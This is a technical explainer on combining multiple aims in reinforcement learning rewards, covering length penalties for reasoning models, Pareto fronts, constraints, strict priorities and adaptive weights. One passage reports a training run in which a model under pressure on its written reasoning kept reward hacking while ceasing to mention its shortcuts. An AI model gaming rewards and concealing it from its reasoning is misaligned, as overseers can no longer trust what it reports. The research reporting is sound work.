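Their own numbers suggest a less surprising explanation, that the weights on length were too high for what the designers wanted, not that weights had stopped working. Using a different reward, described below, they also trained a policy that was more accurate on AIME (57.7 per cent) and ran over the limit more often (12.3 per cent). Under the original reward with a length weight of 1, that policy would score 0.577 + 0.877 = 1.45, while the policy they actually obtained scores 0.531 + 0.998 = 1.53. At 0.5, the comparison is 1.02 against 1.03, and at 0.25 it is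 0.80 against 0.79. The original reward therefore favoured the shorter, less accurate policy down to a weight of about 0.5, and at 0.25 the two are practically tied. These sums are rough because they use test scores rather than training rewards.

When a model can satisfy one reward term almost completely while losing little on the other, a modest change in weight won't alter the outcome, and the useful range of weights may be far below the values that seem natural.

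### Paying for brevity only when the answer is correct

Liu and colleagues instead recommend giving the model the length term only if its answer is right. The table, in which w is the weight on length, compares this with adding the two terms and with the cut-off from *DLER*.

| Answer | Terms added | Length conditioned on correctness | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct, within the limit | 1 + w | 1 + w | 1 |
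| correct, too long | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| wrong, within the limit | w | 0 | 0 |
| wrong, too long | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Conditioning removes the reward for short wrong answers, which is what a model can collect most easily at the start of training. In the experiments, correctness then dipped only slightly in the early steps. These are the AIME results for DeepSeek-R1-7B with GDPO:

| Weight on length | Added: accuracy (%) | Added: over the limit (%) | Conditioned: accuracy (%) | Conditioned: over the limit (%) |
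|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.1 | 0.2 | 57.7 | 12.3 |
| 0.75 | 54.4 | 1.5 | 56.0 | 31.9 |
| 0.5 | 53.8 | 0.8 | 57.7 | 32.1 |
| 0.25 | 54.7 | 3.9 | 57.7 | 32.8 |

At a weight of 1, conditioning raised accuracy by 4.6 points, to slightly above the untrained model's 55.4 per cent, and seven in eight answers were still under the limit. With GRPO, conditioning raised accuracy from 50.2 to 53.3 per cent, but 29.2 per cent of answers exceeded the limit.

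Liu and colleagues add that models respond to the weight more predictably once the length term is conditional. The GRPO runs fit this claim well, as the share of long answers on AIME rose from 29 to 38, 44 and 51 per cent as the weight fell. But with GDPO, nearly all the change on AIME came between weights of 1 and 0.75.

They also say that conditioning forces the model to maximise the more important term first, but a large enough weight on brevity, w, can still favour less accurate answers. Suppose a model can answer a question at length and always be right, or answer briefly and be right 60 per cent of the time. With w = 1, the long answer earns 1 and the brief one earns 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 on average, so the reward favours the brief answer. In general, it does so whenever the brief answer's chance of being right, multiplied by 1 + w, exceeds the long answer's chance. At w = 0.25, the brief answer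 must be more than 80 per cent as likely to be right as the long one to earn a higher average reward. Conditioning removes the reward for being short and wrong, but the designer still has to choose a weight.

A conditional term also gives the model no incentive to be brief on questions it can't solve, which tend to produce the longest answers. This may be a drawback for a designer who mainly wants to save computing time.

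Some terms need less balancing because they reward compatible behaviour. When Liu and colleagues trained the 7B model to write programs, the reward combined the share of tests passed, a conditional length term and, in some runs, a term for code that runs without errors. Adding this last term under GDPO reduced the share of faulty programs on the CodeContests benchmark from 13.2 to 2.5 per cent, while the pass rate barely changed (65.8 and 65.6 per cent). A program has to run before it can pass a test, so the two aims rarely conflict.

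### Is the penalty at fault, or the training?

Before *DLER*, researchers who saw accuracy fall under a length penalty mostly tried to design a better penalty. Liu and colleagues argued in that paper that the penalty was not the main problem, so they kept the crude cut-off at 4,000 tokens and changed the training algorithm.

In one change, Liu and colleagues normalised by the spread of rewards across the whole batch. GRPO divides by the spread within each small group, where rewards are noisy because a cut-off gives zero to many answers that would have turned out correct. On AIME, the change gave about three points more accuracy than GRPO at the same length.

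The model was also losing variety. Training algorithms of this kind limit how far one update can change a token's probability, and they drop tokens beyond that limit from the update. This affected only about 1 per cent of tokens, but many were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which the model uses to start a new line of thought. Raising the upper limit kept these words in the update, and the model continued to try different approaches.

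Finally, the model learned nothing from many questions. Early in training, all 16 answers earned zero on nearly half of the questions, mostly because they exceeded the length limit. Later, all 16 answers were correct and short enough on about 40 per cent of the questions. Liu and colleagues discarded both kinds of question and drew new ones until the batch was full.

With all three changes, the 1.5B model's average response length over five tests fell by 77 per cent, from 10,499 to 2,466 tokens, and its accuracy rose on every test. The 7B model's fell by 69 per cent, from 7,747 to 2,405 tokens, and its accuracy also rose slightly on every test. Liu and colleagues then tried more elaborate penalties with the same training recipe, which produced other compromises between length and accuracy. None gave a model with both shorter responses and higher accuracy than the best they already had.

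The opposing view is that a uniform penalty does not suit questions of unequal difficulty. Arora and Zanette's formula addresses this by comparing each answer only with others to the same question. Laser, a method from other researchers, adjusts the penalty to difficulty. Its 7B model averages 3,209 tokens over the same five tests, which is longer than DLER's average, and is slightly less accurate. But Laser also lacks the improved training, so the comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

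*DLER* also contains some support for the difficulty explanation. In a further round of training, Liu and colleagues lowered the cut-off to 2,000 tokens for questions the model usually got right and left it at 4,000 for the rest. This shortened the 1.5B model's answers by another 15 per cent at similar accuracy. The 7B model's answers became 10 per cent shorter, but its AIME accuracy fell from 55.6 to 53.9 per cent. Liu and colleagues also discard questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. They count this as a repair to the optimisation, but it is also a way of matching training to difficulty.

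Both of their papers report training DeepSeek-R1-7B on the same problems with a limit of 4,000 tokens. Following *DLER*, the GDPO experiments also used a higher clipping limit and discarded uninformative questions.

| Reward and algorithm | AIME accuracy (%) | Average over five tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| untrained | 55.4 | 68.0 |
| terms added, GRPO | 50.2 | 68.3 |
| terms added, GDPO | 53.1 | 68.8 |
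| cut-off, DLER | 55.6 | 69.7 |
| length conditioned, GDPO | 57.7 | 70.4 |

The two rewards that give no credit for a short wrong answer did best. Changing only the algorithm, from GRPO to GDPO, while still adding the two terms together gained half a point on average. Changing only the reward, so that brevity counted only when the answer was correct, gained 1.6 points. The runs differ in length and in details, and the gaps are small, but the results are hard to reconcile with the claim in *DLER* that the design of the penalty matters little. The simple cut-off used there did well partly because it already rewards brevity only when the answer is correct.

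The recipe did not carry over perfectly to a stronger model either. Liu and colleagues applied it to Nemotron-8B with a limit of 6,000 tokens. Average length fell from 5,996 to 2,735 tokens, but AIME accuracy also fell, from 66.4 to 63.5 per cent. They attribute the drop in accuracy to public training problems that are too easy for such a model. They recovered the lost accuracy without more training by taking only the largest quarter of the weight changes, scaling them down to 70 per cent, and adding them to the original model. The merged model scored 66.7 per cent with an average of 3,237 tokens.

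### How long should the reasoning be?

None of these studies offers a formula for the best length, but they narrow it down. Much of what a model writes before this training is unnecessary, since DLER's models became more accurate while writing a third as much text or less. A large part of the saving comes from failed attempts. On AIME, DeepSeek-R1-7B took an average of 245 steps when it was right and 736 when it was wrong. After the training, the figures were 108 and 131. Hard questions lead to both long reasoning and mistakes, so this doesn't mean that one causes the other.

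The right length depends on the question. With the same cut-off, the trained 7B model used about 1,600 tokens per problem on MATH and 3,200 on AIME. Answers can also be too short, even below the limit. Without the step that discards uninformative questions, the model settled at around 2,000 tokens, though the limit was 4,000. With that step, its answers first became shorter and then grew again as it learned to solve harder problems.

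*ShorterBetter* (Yi and Wang, 2025) sets the target length to that of the shortest correct answer in each group of the model's sampled answers, which adapts the target to the question's difficulty. But the shortest correct answer can be a lucky guess, so the target may be too low on questions where guessing sometimes works.

The purpose also matters, because someone who can check answers easily may prefer many short answers to one long answer. In *DLER*, the original 7B model needed 221 seconds to write 16 answers per AIME question, and at least one was correct for 83 per cent of the questions. The model trained to write shorter answers reached the same percentage with 256 answers in 85 seconds. This helps only if there is a way to pick out a correct answer from the 256.

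Token counts also don't reflect which tokens the model drops. Xie and colleagues trained models to replace parts of their written reasoning with internal vectors that can't be read as text. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM-Hard fell from 54.7 to 17.3 per cent when it compressed arbitrary stretches, but only to 51.8 per cent when it kept the numbers as text. A length penalty deducts as much for a token in an intermediate result as for one in a filler phrase, so the model has to learn through training which it can omit.

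### When the reward depends on the written reasoning

A reward term can also depend on what the model writes, which makes its effects harder to see. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Google measured how often the model took shortcuts, a form of reward hacking, and how often it mentioned them.

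In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) quotes figures showing that words related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end.

If the signs in the solutions track actual shortcuts, the model took 126 shortcuts at the end of the run for every 100 at the start. The number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Most of the drop in hacking-related words would then come from the model writing less about the shortcuts it still mentioned. Anyone who judged the run by the reasoning alone would have thought hacking had fallen by more than half.

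If mentioning a shortcut lowers the reward, a model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut and whatever reward it earned, or by taking the shortcut without mentioning it, which loses no reward. Increasing the penalty's weight does not help, because the model can still avoid the penalty by leaving out the words. In a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible, the amount of hacking-related language stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that the direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

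A length penalty creates a weaker incentive of the same kind. A sentence disclosing a shortcut adds tokens without helping the answer pass the checker, so omitting it slightly increases the model's reward. *DLER* and *GDPO* measured accuracy and length but did not test whether the shorter reasoning still disclosed shortcuts.

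## When is a weighted sum the wrong way to combine aims?

A designer who dislikes a trained policy usually changes a weight and trains again. This can fail because some policies never have the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights. Suppose a robot arm can learn three policies, which score as follows on accuracy and speed.

| Policy | Accuracy | Speed | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| careful | 1 | 0 | w |
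| hasty | 0 | 1 | 1 − w |
| balanced | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Only the ratio of the weights matters, so let accuracy have weight w and speed 1 − w. The careful policy then scores w and the hasty policy scores 1 − w. At least one of these is always 0.5 or more, and the balanced policy scores less than 0.5, so it never scores highest. If a designer raises w from 0 to 1, the arm switches directly from hasty to careful at 0.5.

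The reason is geometric. If each policy is a point on a graph, with accuracy on one axis and speed on the other, points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. Maximising the sum means sliding this line outwards until it touches the last point. The careful and hasty policies lie on a line through (0.5, 0.5), and the balanced policy lies just inside it. Whatever the weights, the sliding line therefore passes the balanced policy before it reaches at least one of the others. Only policies on the outer boundary of the convex hull, the smallest convex shape containing all the points, can maximise the sum.

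The balanced policy is still a reasonable choice, because neither alternative is at least as good on both aims. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy beats in this way. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) uses the example of a mining company to explain the difference between the front and the hull. If the company sells two minerals at market prices, those prices are the right weights. But its owner may prefer a site that yields some of each mineral, to serve different clients, even if that site would not bring in the most money at any prices.

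### Balance on average or every time

One reply is that the arm could alternate between the careful and hasty policies. It would then average (0.5, 0.5), which is better than (0.45, 0.45) on both aims. Roijers and colleagues describe a similar example, adapted from White, in which three actions give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Alternating between the first two yields (3, 3) every two steps, whereas repeating the third yields (2, 2). Alternating remains better on both aims with any discount factor above 0.5.

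Choosing at random between specialized policies works well for a mine, because the minerals accumulate. It doesn't help someone who needs a robot arm to be reasonably fast and accurate on every attempt, since each attempt fails on either speed or accuracy. Roijers and colleagues also point out that flipping a coin to choose a patient's treatment may be inappropriate.

*Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) distinguishes two criteria. The first averages the returns and then calculates how useful that average is to the user. The second calculates how useful each episode is and then averages the results. Suppose usefulness equals the lower of the two scores. Choosing between the careful and hasty policies by a coin flip is then worth 0.5 under the first criterion and 0 under the second, while the balanced policy is worth 0.45 under both.

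*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) states that weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal policy if policies may act randomly. A weighted sum still won't find the balanced policy, because that policy is no longer on the Pareto front once the coin flip is available. Training isn't guaranteed to find the coin flip either. With equal weights, the careful policy, the hasty policy and every mixture of the two score 0.5, so training could produce any of them.

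The constant-speed arm described earlier has the same problem. With a target at distance 1, a penalty of 1 per second and a four-second deadline, no effort weight made it take three seconds. A reach of T seconds uses 1/T units of effort, so a three-second reach uses 0.33. An arm that reaches in two seconds on two attempts out of three, and stays still on the third, uses the same effort on average, but its average time penalty is 2.67 instead of 3. The slow reach therefore never has the best weighted sum, even though it arrives every time.

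### Combining the totals in another way

A designer who wants balance can use the lower of the two scores as the reward at the end of each episode. The two extreme policies then earn 0 and the balanced one earns 0.45. The designer can also use the Chebyshev function, which multiplies a policy's shortfall from an ideal point on each aim by a weight and takes the largest result as the penalty. With (1, 1) as the ideal point and weights of 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 for each extreme policy and 0.275 for the balanced one.

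Functions such as the minimum are harder to train on than a weighted sum because their values at each step don't add up to their value for the whole episode. Suppose an agent scores (0, 3) on two aims at one step and (3, 0) at the next. The minimum is 0 at each step, but the minimum of the two totals is 3. Rewarding the agent with the minimum at every step would therefore train it on the wrong objective, and rewarding it only at the end makes the reward sparse.

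The agent may also have to remember the rewards it has collected. In an example from Roijers and colleagues, there are two rewards, and utility is the smaller of their totals. The agent's last action can add either (4, 4) or (0, 5). If it has already collected (3, 3), the first action is better because the smaller total is 7 instead of 3. If it has collected (5, 0), the second is better because the smaller total is 5 instead of 4. A policy based only on the current situation can't choose correctly in both cases.

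*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) compared these approaches on a version of Deep Sea Treasure, a small test problem in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time to reach it. The weighted sum had trouble finding policies in the parts of the front that bend inwards. The Chebyshev function, which can in principle select more policies, did much better but still missed some. With both functions, the agent also lost some policies it had already found.

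### A limit in place of a weight

A designer can also maximise one aim while keeping another within a limit. For an arm, the problem becomes

maximise task return, subject to effort ≤ d

where effort is the average total per episode and d is the designer's limit. A common method turns this back into a weighted sum, task − λ·(effort − d), and adjusts λ (lambda) during training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(effort − d))

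λ rises when the arm exceeds the limit, which increases the penalty on effort, and falls when the arm is below the limit. It stops at zero because a negative λ would reward effort. The step size η (eta) controls how quickly λ changes.

For example, the constant-speed arm's best reach takes √λ seconds and requires an effort of 1/√λ. With an effort limit of 1, a starting λ of 0.25 and η = 0.5, the arm first reaches in half a second with an effort of 2, so λ rises by 0.5 × (2 − 1) to 0.75. The next reach takes 0.87 seconds with an effort of 1.15, and λ rises to 0.83. The updates continue until λ is 1 and the reach takes one second, so the designer doesn't need to know the right weight in advance.

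A limit is often easier to choose than a weight, such as 0.002 on torque, because only the limit has a meaning of its own. An engineer can read a motor's maximum torque from its data sheet, or decide that a foot should clear the ground by seven centimetres.

But the method can fail, for example when η is too large. With η = 4 in the same example, the first update raises λ from 0.25 to 4.25. The arm stands still at any weight above 4, so its effort drops to 0 and the next update returns λ to 0.25. Training then alternates between reaching with an effort of 2 and not moving at all. The average effort is 1, so a designer who looked only at the average would think the limit had been met.

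A smaller η doesn't always help. Suppose the limit is 0.33, which a three-second reach satisfies. The arm uses at least 0.5 when λ is below 4, which raises λ, and stands still when λ is above 4, which lowers it again. λ therefore hovers around 4, but the arm never makes the three-second reach because at each moment it is still maximising a weighted sum.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which no weighted sum of the rewards produces the desired policy, so the usual updates can fail. They instead show the agent the current λ and keep updating it while the agent acts. The agent can then satisfy the limits over time by switching between behaviours. This suits limits on a running total, such as energy use, better than requirements that each attempt must meet.

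Constraints can also be impossible to meet together. The arm needs an effort of at least 0.25 to travel a distance of 1 within four seconds. If the designer requires arrival on every attempt and an effort below 0.2, at least one constraint is always violated, and its weight keeps rising. If the designer limits only effort, the arm can meet that limit by staying still.

### Eleven constraints for a walking robot

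Constraints could replace many of the penalties in a walking robot's reward. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) kept three reward terms, for following the commanded velocity, using little torque and moving smoothly, and turned everything else into 11 constraints. Some limit how often something may happen. For example, body parts other than the feet may touch something in at most 2.5 per cent of time steps. Others limit an average, such as the sliding speed of feet on the ground, which may average at most 0.2 metres per second.

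Kim and colleagues avoided the λ update because such methods are sensitive to their settings and often unstable. They added a barrier to the objective for each constraint:

log(d − cost) / t

The barrier term changes little while the cost is well below the limit d, but falls steeply as the cost approaches d. A constraint that the robot easily satisfies therefore has almost no effect, and the designer doesn't need to remove it. The setting t controls how close to the limit the steep part begins. Because the barrier is not linear in the cost, it can in principle hold an agent at a policy that no fixed weight would select.

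The logarithm is undefined when the cost exceeds the limit, and an untrained robot breaks most limits. So Kim and colleagues loosen each violated limit to slightly above the robot's current cost, then tighten it as the robot improves.

The seven robots trained in simulation, six with four legs and one with two, weighed from 11 to 135 kilograms. The torque weight was the only weight that had to change between robots. Even with an automatic correction for mass, it ranged from 0.001 for the humanoid Atlas to 0.03 for the small Mini-cheetah, so it still had to be set carefully. Some limits also changed with the robot's size. The required foot clearance was 5 centimetres for the small robots and 15 for Atlas, an adjustment an engineer can make without training anything.

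A separate comparison started with a reward for speed and low torque, then added either penalties or constraints to try to remove unwanted contact, foot slip and an irregular gait.

| | Training rounds | Speed reward | Foot slip (m/s) | Gait mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting reward | – | 0.94 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| With penalties | 9 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| With constraints | 3 | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

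With penalties, the researchers tried weights of 1, 100 and 10,000 on body contact before it nearly disappeared. A weight of 10,000 on slip then reduced the speed reward to 0.78, so they went back to 1,000. With constraints, the first limit they tried worked each time. This example shows how the two kinds of adjustment differ in practice, but it covers only one scenario, and the researchers chose the sequence of weights themselves. Someone who began with larger penalties would have needed fewer rounds.

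The evidence on moving a design to another robot is more mixed. Kim and colleagues tuned a reward with 12 terms and no constraints for a robot called Raibo, then applied it to ANYmal C, which weighs twice as much. ANYmal C followed commands poorly, whereas the version with constraints worked about as well on both robots. But the constrained version followed commands less accurately on Raibo, with an error of 0.50 compared with 0.36. A steeper reward for following commands, with new weights, reduced its error on Raibo to 0.37. With this reward, the error rose to 0.55 on ANYmal C, so the design transferred less smoothly than Kim and colleagues suggest.

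The barrier has its own settings to tune. When t was too large, the robot violated some limits, and when it was too small, the robot stayed so far from them that it followed commands less well. But one pair of settings worked for all seven robots.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) trains the two-legged robot Bolt with rewards for following the commanded velocity and with constraints on safety, posture and gait. *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025) lets constraints differ between training and deployment. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) keeps penalties for undesired behaviour but adapts their weights during learning.

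### Strict priorities

Sometimes one aim should always take priority over another. A delivery robot should stay off lawns where it can, but it must not attempt a kerb it can't climb, no matter how much grass that would avoid. A strict priority, also called a lexicographic ordering, compares options on the first aim and uses the second aim only to break ties.

Fixed weights can reproduce a strict priority between terms only if the designer knows how large each term can get. Suppose a robot's reward function gives a kerb a penalty of 10 and each metre of lawn a penalty of 1. The robot avoids the kerb as long as the alternative route crosses less than 10 metres of grass. If the alternative crosses 28 metres, the robot chooses the kerb.

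A weighted sum can at least partly preserve the priority of one aim over another when the range of each term is known. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains language models that search for documents before answering. The answer gets a score from 0 to 1, and progress in finding documents adds at most 0.25, so a perfect answer always earns more than one that scores 0. But search progress can still change which of two partially correct answers earns more. An answer that scores 0.4 with full search progress earns 0.65, while an answer that scores 0.6 with no search progress earns only 0.6.

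Jia and How (2026), in *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences*, impose a strict order on robots that have already been trained. Their method leaves the policy unchanged and adjusts the paths it proposes just before the robot moves. Let g be the cost of infeasible movement, such as hitting a kerb, and f the cost of ignoring a preference, such as driving on grass. Each adjustment moves the path a small step in the direction

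−(∇f + λ·∇g)

where ∇f and ∇g are the directions in which each cost rises fastest. At every step, the method calculates the smallest λ that reduces g by a required amount. If satisfying the preference already does that, λ is zero. The robot then chooses among the adjusted paths by keeping those with nearly the lowest g, then those with nearly the lowest f, and finally those that make the most progress.

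In 60 simulated deliveries, each with a feasible route that stayed on the pavement, the original policy completed 44 on average and drove 9.2 metres on grass per delivery. With strict priorities, the robot completed 56 and drove 2.6 metres on grass. Three weighted sums were also tested, and their best results on each measure were 51 completed deliveries and 6.3 metres on grass. The robot with strict priorities travelled about nine metres further per delivery, and in three of 180 attempts it followed the grass-free route into a dead end.

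On a set of tasks where a robot arm moves objects, a tuned weighted sum did equally well. Jia and How had expected this because the movements are short and the costs stay in a similar range. In another experiment, where a robot arm had to steer a rod between six obstacles along a requested route, they varied the size of each adjustment step.

| Method | Success, step 8 (%) | Step 16 (%) | Step 32 (%) |
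|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight 0.1 | 95.6 | 93.3 | 73.3 |
| Fixed weight 1 | 100 | 93.3 | 55.6 |
| Fixed weight 10 | 89.4 | 77.2 | 52.8 |
| Strict priority | 100 | 100 | 75.0 |

The best fixed weight on feasibility was 1 at the smallest step size, 8, and 0.1 at the largest, 32. This may be because the step size multiplies the weight, so these settings push the path away from obstacles with strengths of 8 and 3.2. A weight of 1 at the largest step would push with a strength of 32, which may be too strong. This explanation is a guess, since only three weights were tested, but the result shows that a setting outside the objective can change which weight works.

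The strict ordering needed no such adjustment, but it was barely better than the best fixed weight at the largest step. It also has its own settings, including a tolerance within which two costs count as equal. Without that tolerance, a negligible gain in feasibility would outweigh any amount of grass.

These experiments concern movements chosen by a trained policy, so they don't show that strict priorities would work equally well as a training objective. Roijers and colleagues note that a constraint is a kind of priority, because any policy that meets it ranks above any policy that doesn't. Unlike a strict ordering, a constraint requires no further improvement once the limit is met.

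### Weights that follow the agent's progress

Other methods keep the weighted sum but change its weights as the agent learns. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models learn some reward terms sooner than others. Once nearly every answer earns the same reward on one term, the remaining differences are mostly noise, and a fixed weight keeps that noise in the training signal. GDPO, which normalises each term separately, can even magnify the noise.

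SAW measures how much the rewards for each term still vary, using the coefficient of variation:

CV = standard deviation / mean

Each term's weight is its coefficient of variation (CV) in the current batch divided by the sum of all the terms' CVs. If 90 per cent of answers are correct and 20 per cent have the right format, and each term is either 0 or 1, the CVs are 0.33 for correctness and 2 for format. Correctness therefore gets a weight of 0.14 and format gets 0.86.

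He and colleagues trained models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to call software tools, and tested them on a public benchmark.

| Model and algorithm | Equal weights: accuracy (%) | SAW: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GRPO | 32.55 | 33.53 |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 33.82 | 34.02 |
| 3B, GRPO | 36.27 | 36.35 |
| 3B, GDPO | 35.58 | 36.62 |

The gains range from 0.1 to 1 percentage point. He and colleagues tested each trained model four times and averaged the results, which doesn't show how much the results would vary if they repeated the training. On a summarisation task, SAW raised the combined score for quality and conciseness from 18.2 to 18.8 out of 20 with GRPO, and from 18.8 to 19.1 with GDPO. SAW added less than 3 per cent to training time, while a method that compares the gradients of the terms added about 160 to 190 per cent.

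A low CV doesn't necessarily mean that the model has mastered a term. In the tool-calling task, the correctness reward can be negative, so SAW first shifts it to be positive. This raises the mean without changing the spread, which lowers the CV. He and colleagues acknowledge this effect but say it did not change which term had the higher CV in their experiments. Still, the models get about a third of the test cases right, so they have plenty left to learn about correctness.

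SAW also doesn't account for how important each term is. If a term is either 0 or 1, and is 1 for only one answer in a hundred, its CV is about 10, however trivial the term is. A designer can multiply SAW's weights by fixed weights that reflect importance, but choosing those fixed weights is the original problem. He et al. tested only rewards with two terms.

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead use targets in *JudgePanel*, which trains a language model to judge other models' answers and rewards its verdict, the quality of its deliberation, its efficiency and its format. A term's weight rises while its average reward is below a target, and falls more slowly than it rose once the average is above the target. This resembles the λ update for constraints. As with λ, an unreachable target would push the weight up, but Qian and colleagues cap every weight. They report that adaptive weights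 did better than fixed ones.

Both methods can help an agent learn terms at different speeds. Neither can make the balanced policy from the start of this section score highest, because the reward is still a weighted sum at every step of training.

### Can one number express every goal?

The more general dispute behind these methods is whether a single reward can represent any goal. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals can be understood as maximising the expected sum of one number received over time. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what counts as a goal.

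A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel and colleagues considered three kinds of goal: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each kind, they found goals that no Markov reward can express. They also provided efficient algorithms that find a suitable Markov reward when one exists.

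For example, suppose an agent passes two junctions, and the designer is happy if it turns left at both or right at both. Left turns earn a₁ at the first junction and a₂ at the second, and right turns earn b₁ and b₂. The acceptable routes then earn a₁ + a₂ and b₁ + b₂, and the unacceptable ones earn a₁ + b₂ and b₁ + a₂. Both pairs have the same total, so the acceptable routes can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones. If the agent's state includes its first turn, however, a reward of 1 for matching turns solves the problem.

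*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), by Bowling and colleagues, asks when one reward is sufficient. It starts from a person's preferences between possible outcomes, including gambles. A Markov reward can represent them exactly when they satisfy five conditions. Four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

- The person can compare any two outcomes.
- The comparisons are consistent, so preferring A to B and B to C means preferring A to C.
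- Mixing the same third outcome into two gambles doesn't change which is better.
- If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

The fifth condition is, roughly, that putting the same event before two possible futures can discount the difference between them but must not reverse it. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) finds that without a condition of this kind, an agent may need a second signal that multiplies later rewards.

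Strict priorities violate the fourth condition. If driving over any amount of grass is better than attempting a kerb, then even a tiny chance of attempting one is worse than driving across the lawn, so no gamble that risks a kerb is exactly as good as crossing the lawn. Knox and colleagues' method of reading a risk tolerance from a reward needs such a gamble. Someone who refuses to compare safety with convenience violates the first condition. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore warns that using a reward excludes goals that people regard as incomparable or impossible to trade off.

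In 2021, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued in *Reward is enough* that maximising reward could account for intelligence in general. Their best argument for a single number is that it can represent weighted combinations, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk, so they see no need for a separate method for each kind of problem. In support, *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* points out that a reward of +1 for every action a chosen policy would take, and −1 for any other, makes that policy the best. A single reward can therefore select even the balanced policy that no weighted sum of accuracy and speed could select.

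But the designer would have to know the policy already. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew and colleagues argue for keeping the aims separate. The strongest practical reason to do so is that people may not know their preferences before training, or may change them later. Roijers and colleagues describe a transport system that must balance delays against pollution, where the price of pollution permits changes daily. Planners can compute a set of policies once and choose among them when they know the price. Roijers and colleagues also argue that people find it easier to choose between real alternatives than to assign weights to hypothetical ones.

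The two sides are partly answering different questions. A suitable single reward exists for many goals, including some that a weighted sum of the obvious terms can't express. But the designer still has to find it, and the user can't get a different trade-off later from a policy trained on it. A designer who knows that speed and accuracy both matter on every attempt can reward the lower of the two scores. If the designer doesn't yet know how much speed to give up for accuracy, that is a good reason to train several policies and compare them.

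## Why do weights that work in one setting fail in another?

Designers often copy a reward function from an earlier project, or keep their own when they switch to another algorithm or robot. Even when the goal is the same, the old weights can produce a much worse policy. Booth and colleagues use the term "learning context" for everything in training except the reward: the learning algorithm, its settings and the environment.

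### The same rewards with different algorithms

Booth's test task is a version of the grid world with food and water from the first section. As before, the agent can't eat while thirsty, and the task metric is the number of steps on which it is not hungry. Each episode lasts 200 steps. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The reward depends only on hunger and thirst, so it consists of four numbers, one each for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. In that order, the task metric is [0, 0, 1, 1].

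Booth and colleagues let each number be 0, ±0.05, ±0.1, ±0.5 or ±1. Removing combinations that obviously encourage the wrong behaviour left 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a table of the return it expects from every action in every state. Then they changed the discount factor or the learning rate (how far each new experience shifts the estimates) and trained again. Each reward function's score was the total number of steps without hunger over all 2,000 training episodes, so it measured both how fast the agents learned and how good they became.

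Three other algorithms, DDQN, PPO and A2C, use neural networks and take much longer to train. DDQN estimates the return of each action, as Q-learning does, while PPO and A2C adjust the policy directly. To compare the algorithms, Booth's team used only 107 reward functions, all written by human experts, and trained for 5,000 episodes.

They compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's τ (tau), which is the share of reward pairs that two contexts put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, with a correction for ties. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated rankings give about 0.

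| Number of rewards | Contexts compared | τ |
|---|---|---|
| 5,196 | discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 |
| 5,196 | discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 5,196 | discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 5,196 | learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 107 | PPO and A2C | 0.25 |
| 107 | PPO and Q-learning | 0.13 |
| 107 | PPO and DDQN | −0.04 |
| 107 | A2C and DDQN | −0.01 |
| 107 | A2C and Q-learning | −0.08 |
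| 107 | DDQN and Q-learning | −0.06 |

Two discount factors give the same ranking of two randomly chosen rewards only about 53 or 54 per cent of the time (τ = 0.07), which is barely better than chance. PPO and A2C give the same ranking about 62 per cent of the time. Similar algorithms don't always produce more similar rankings. DDQN and Q-learning both estimate the value of actions, but their rankings are unrelated.

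The reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] scored 232,055 with DDQN, or about 46 steps without hunger per episode, but only 107 with A2C, or one such step in every 47 episodes. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 139,000 with DDQN and 15,000 with A2C. The gap shrank, as usually happens when researchers repeat the most extreme of many results, but DDQN still scored nine times as much.

### Why a training setting can change the best reward

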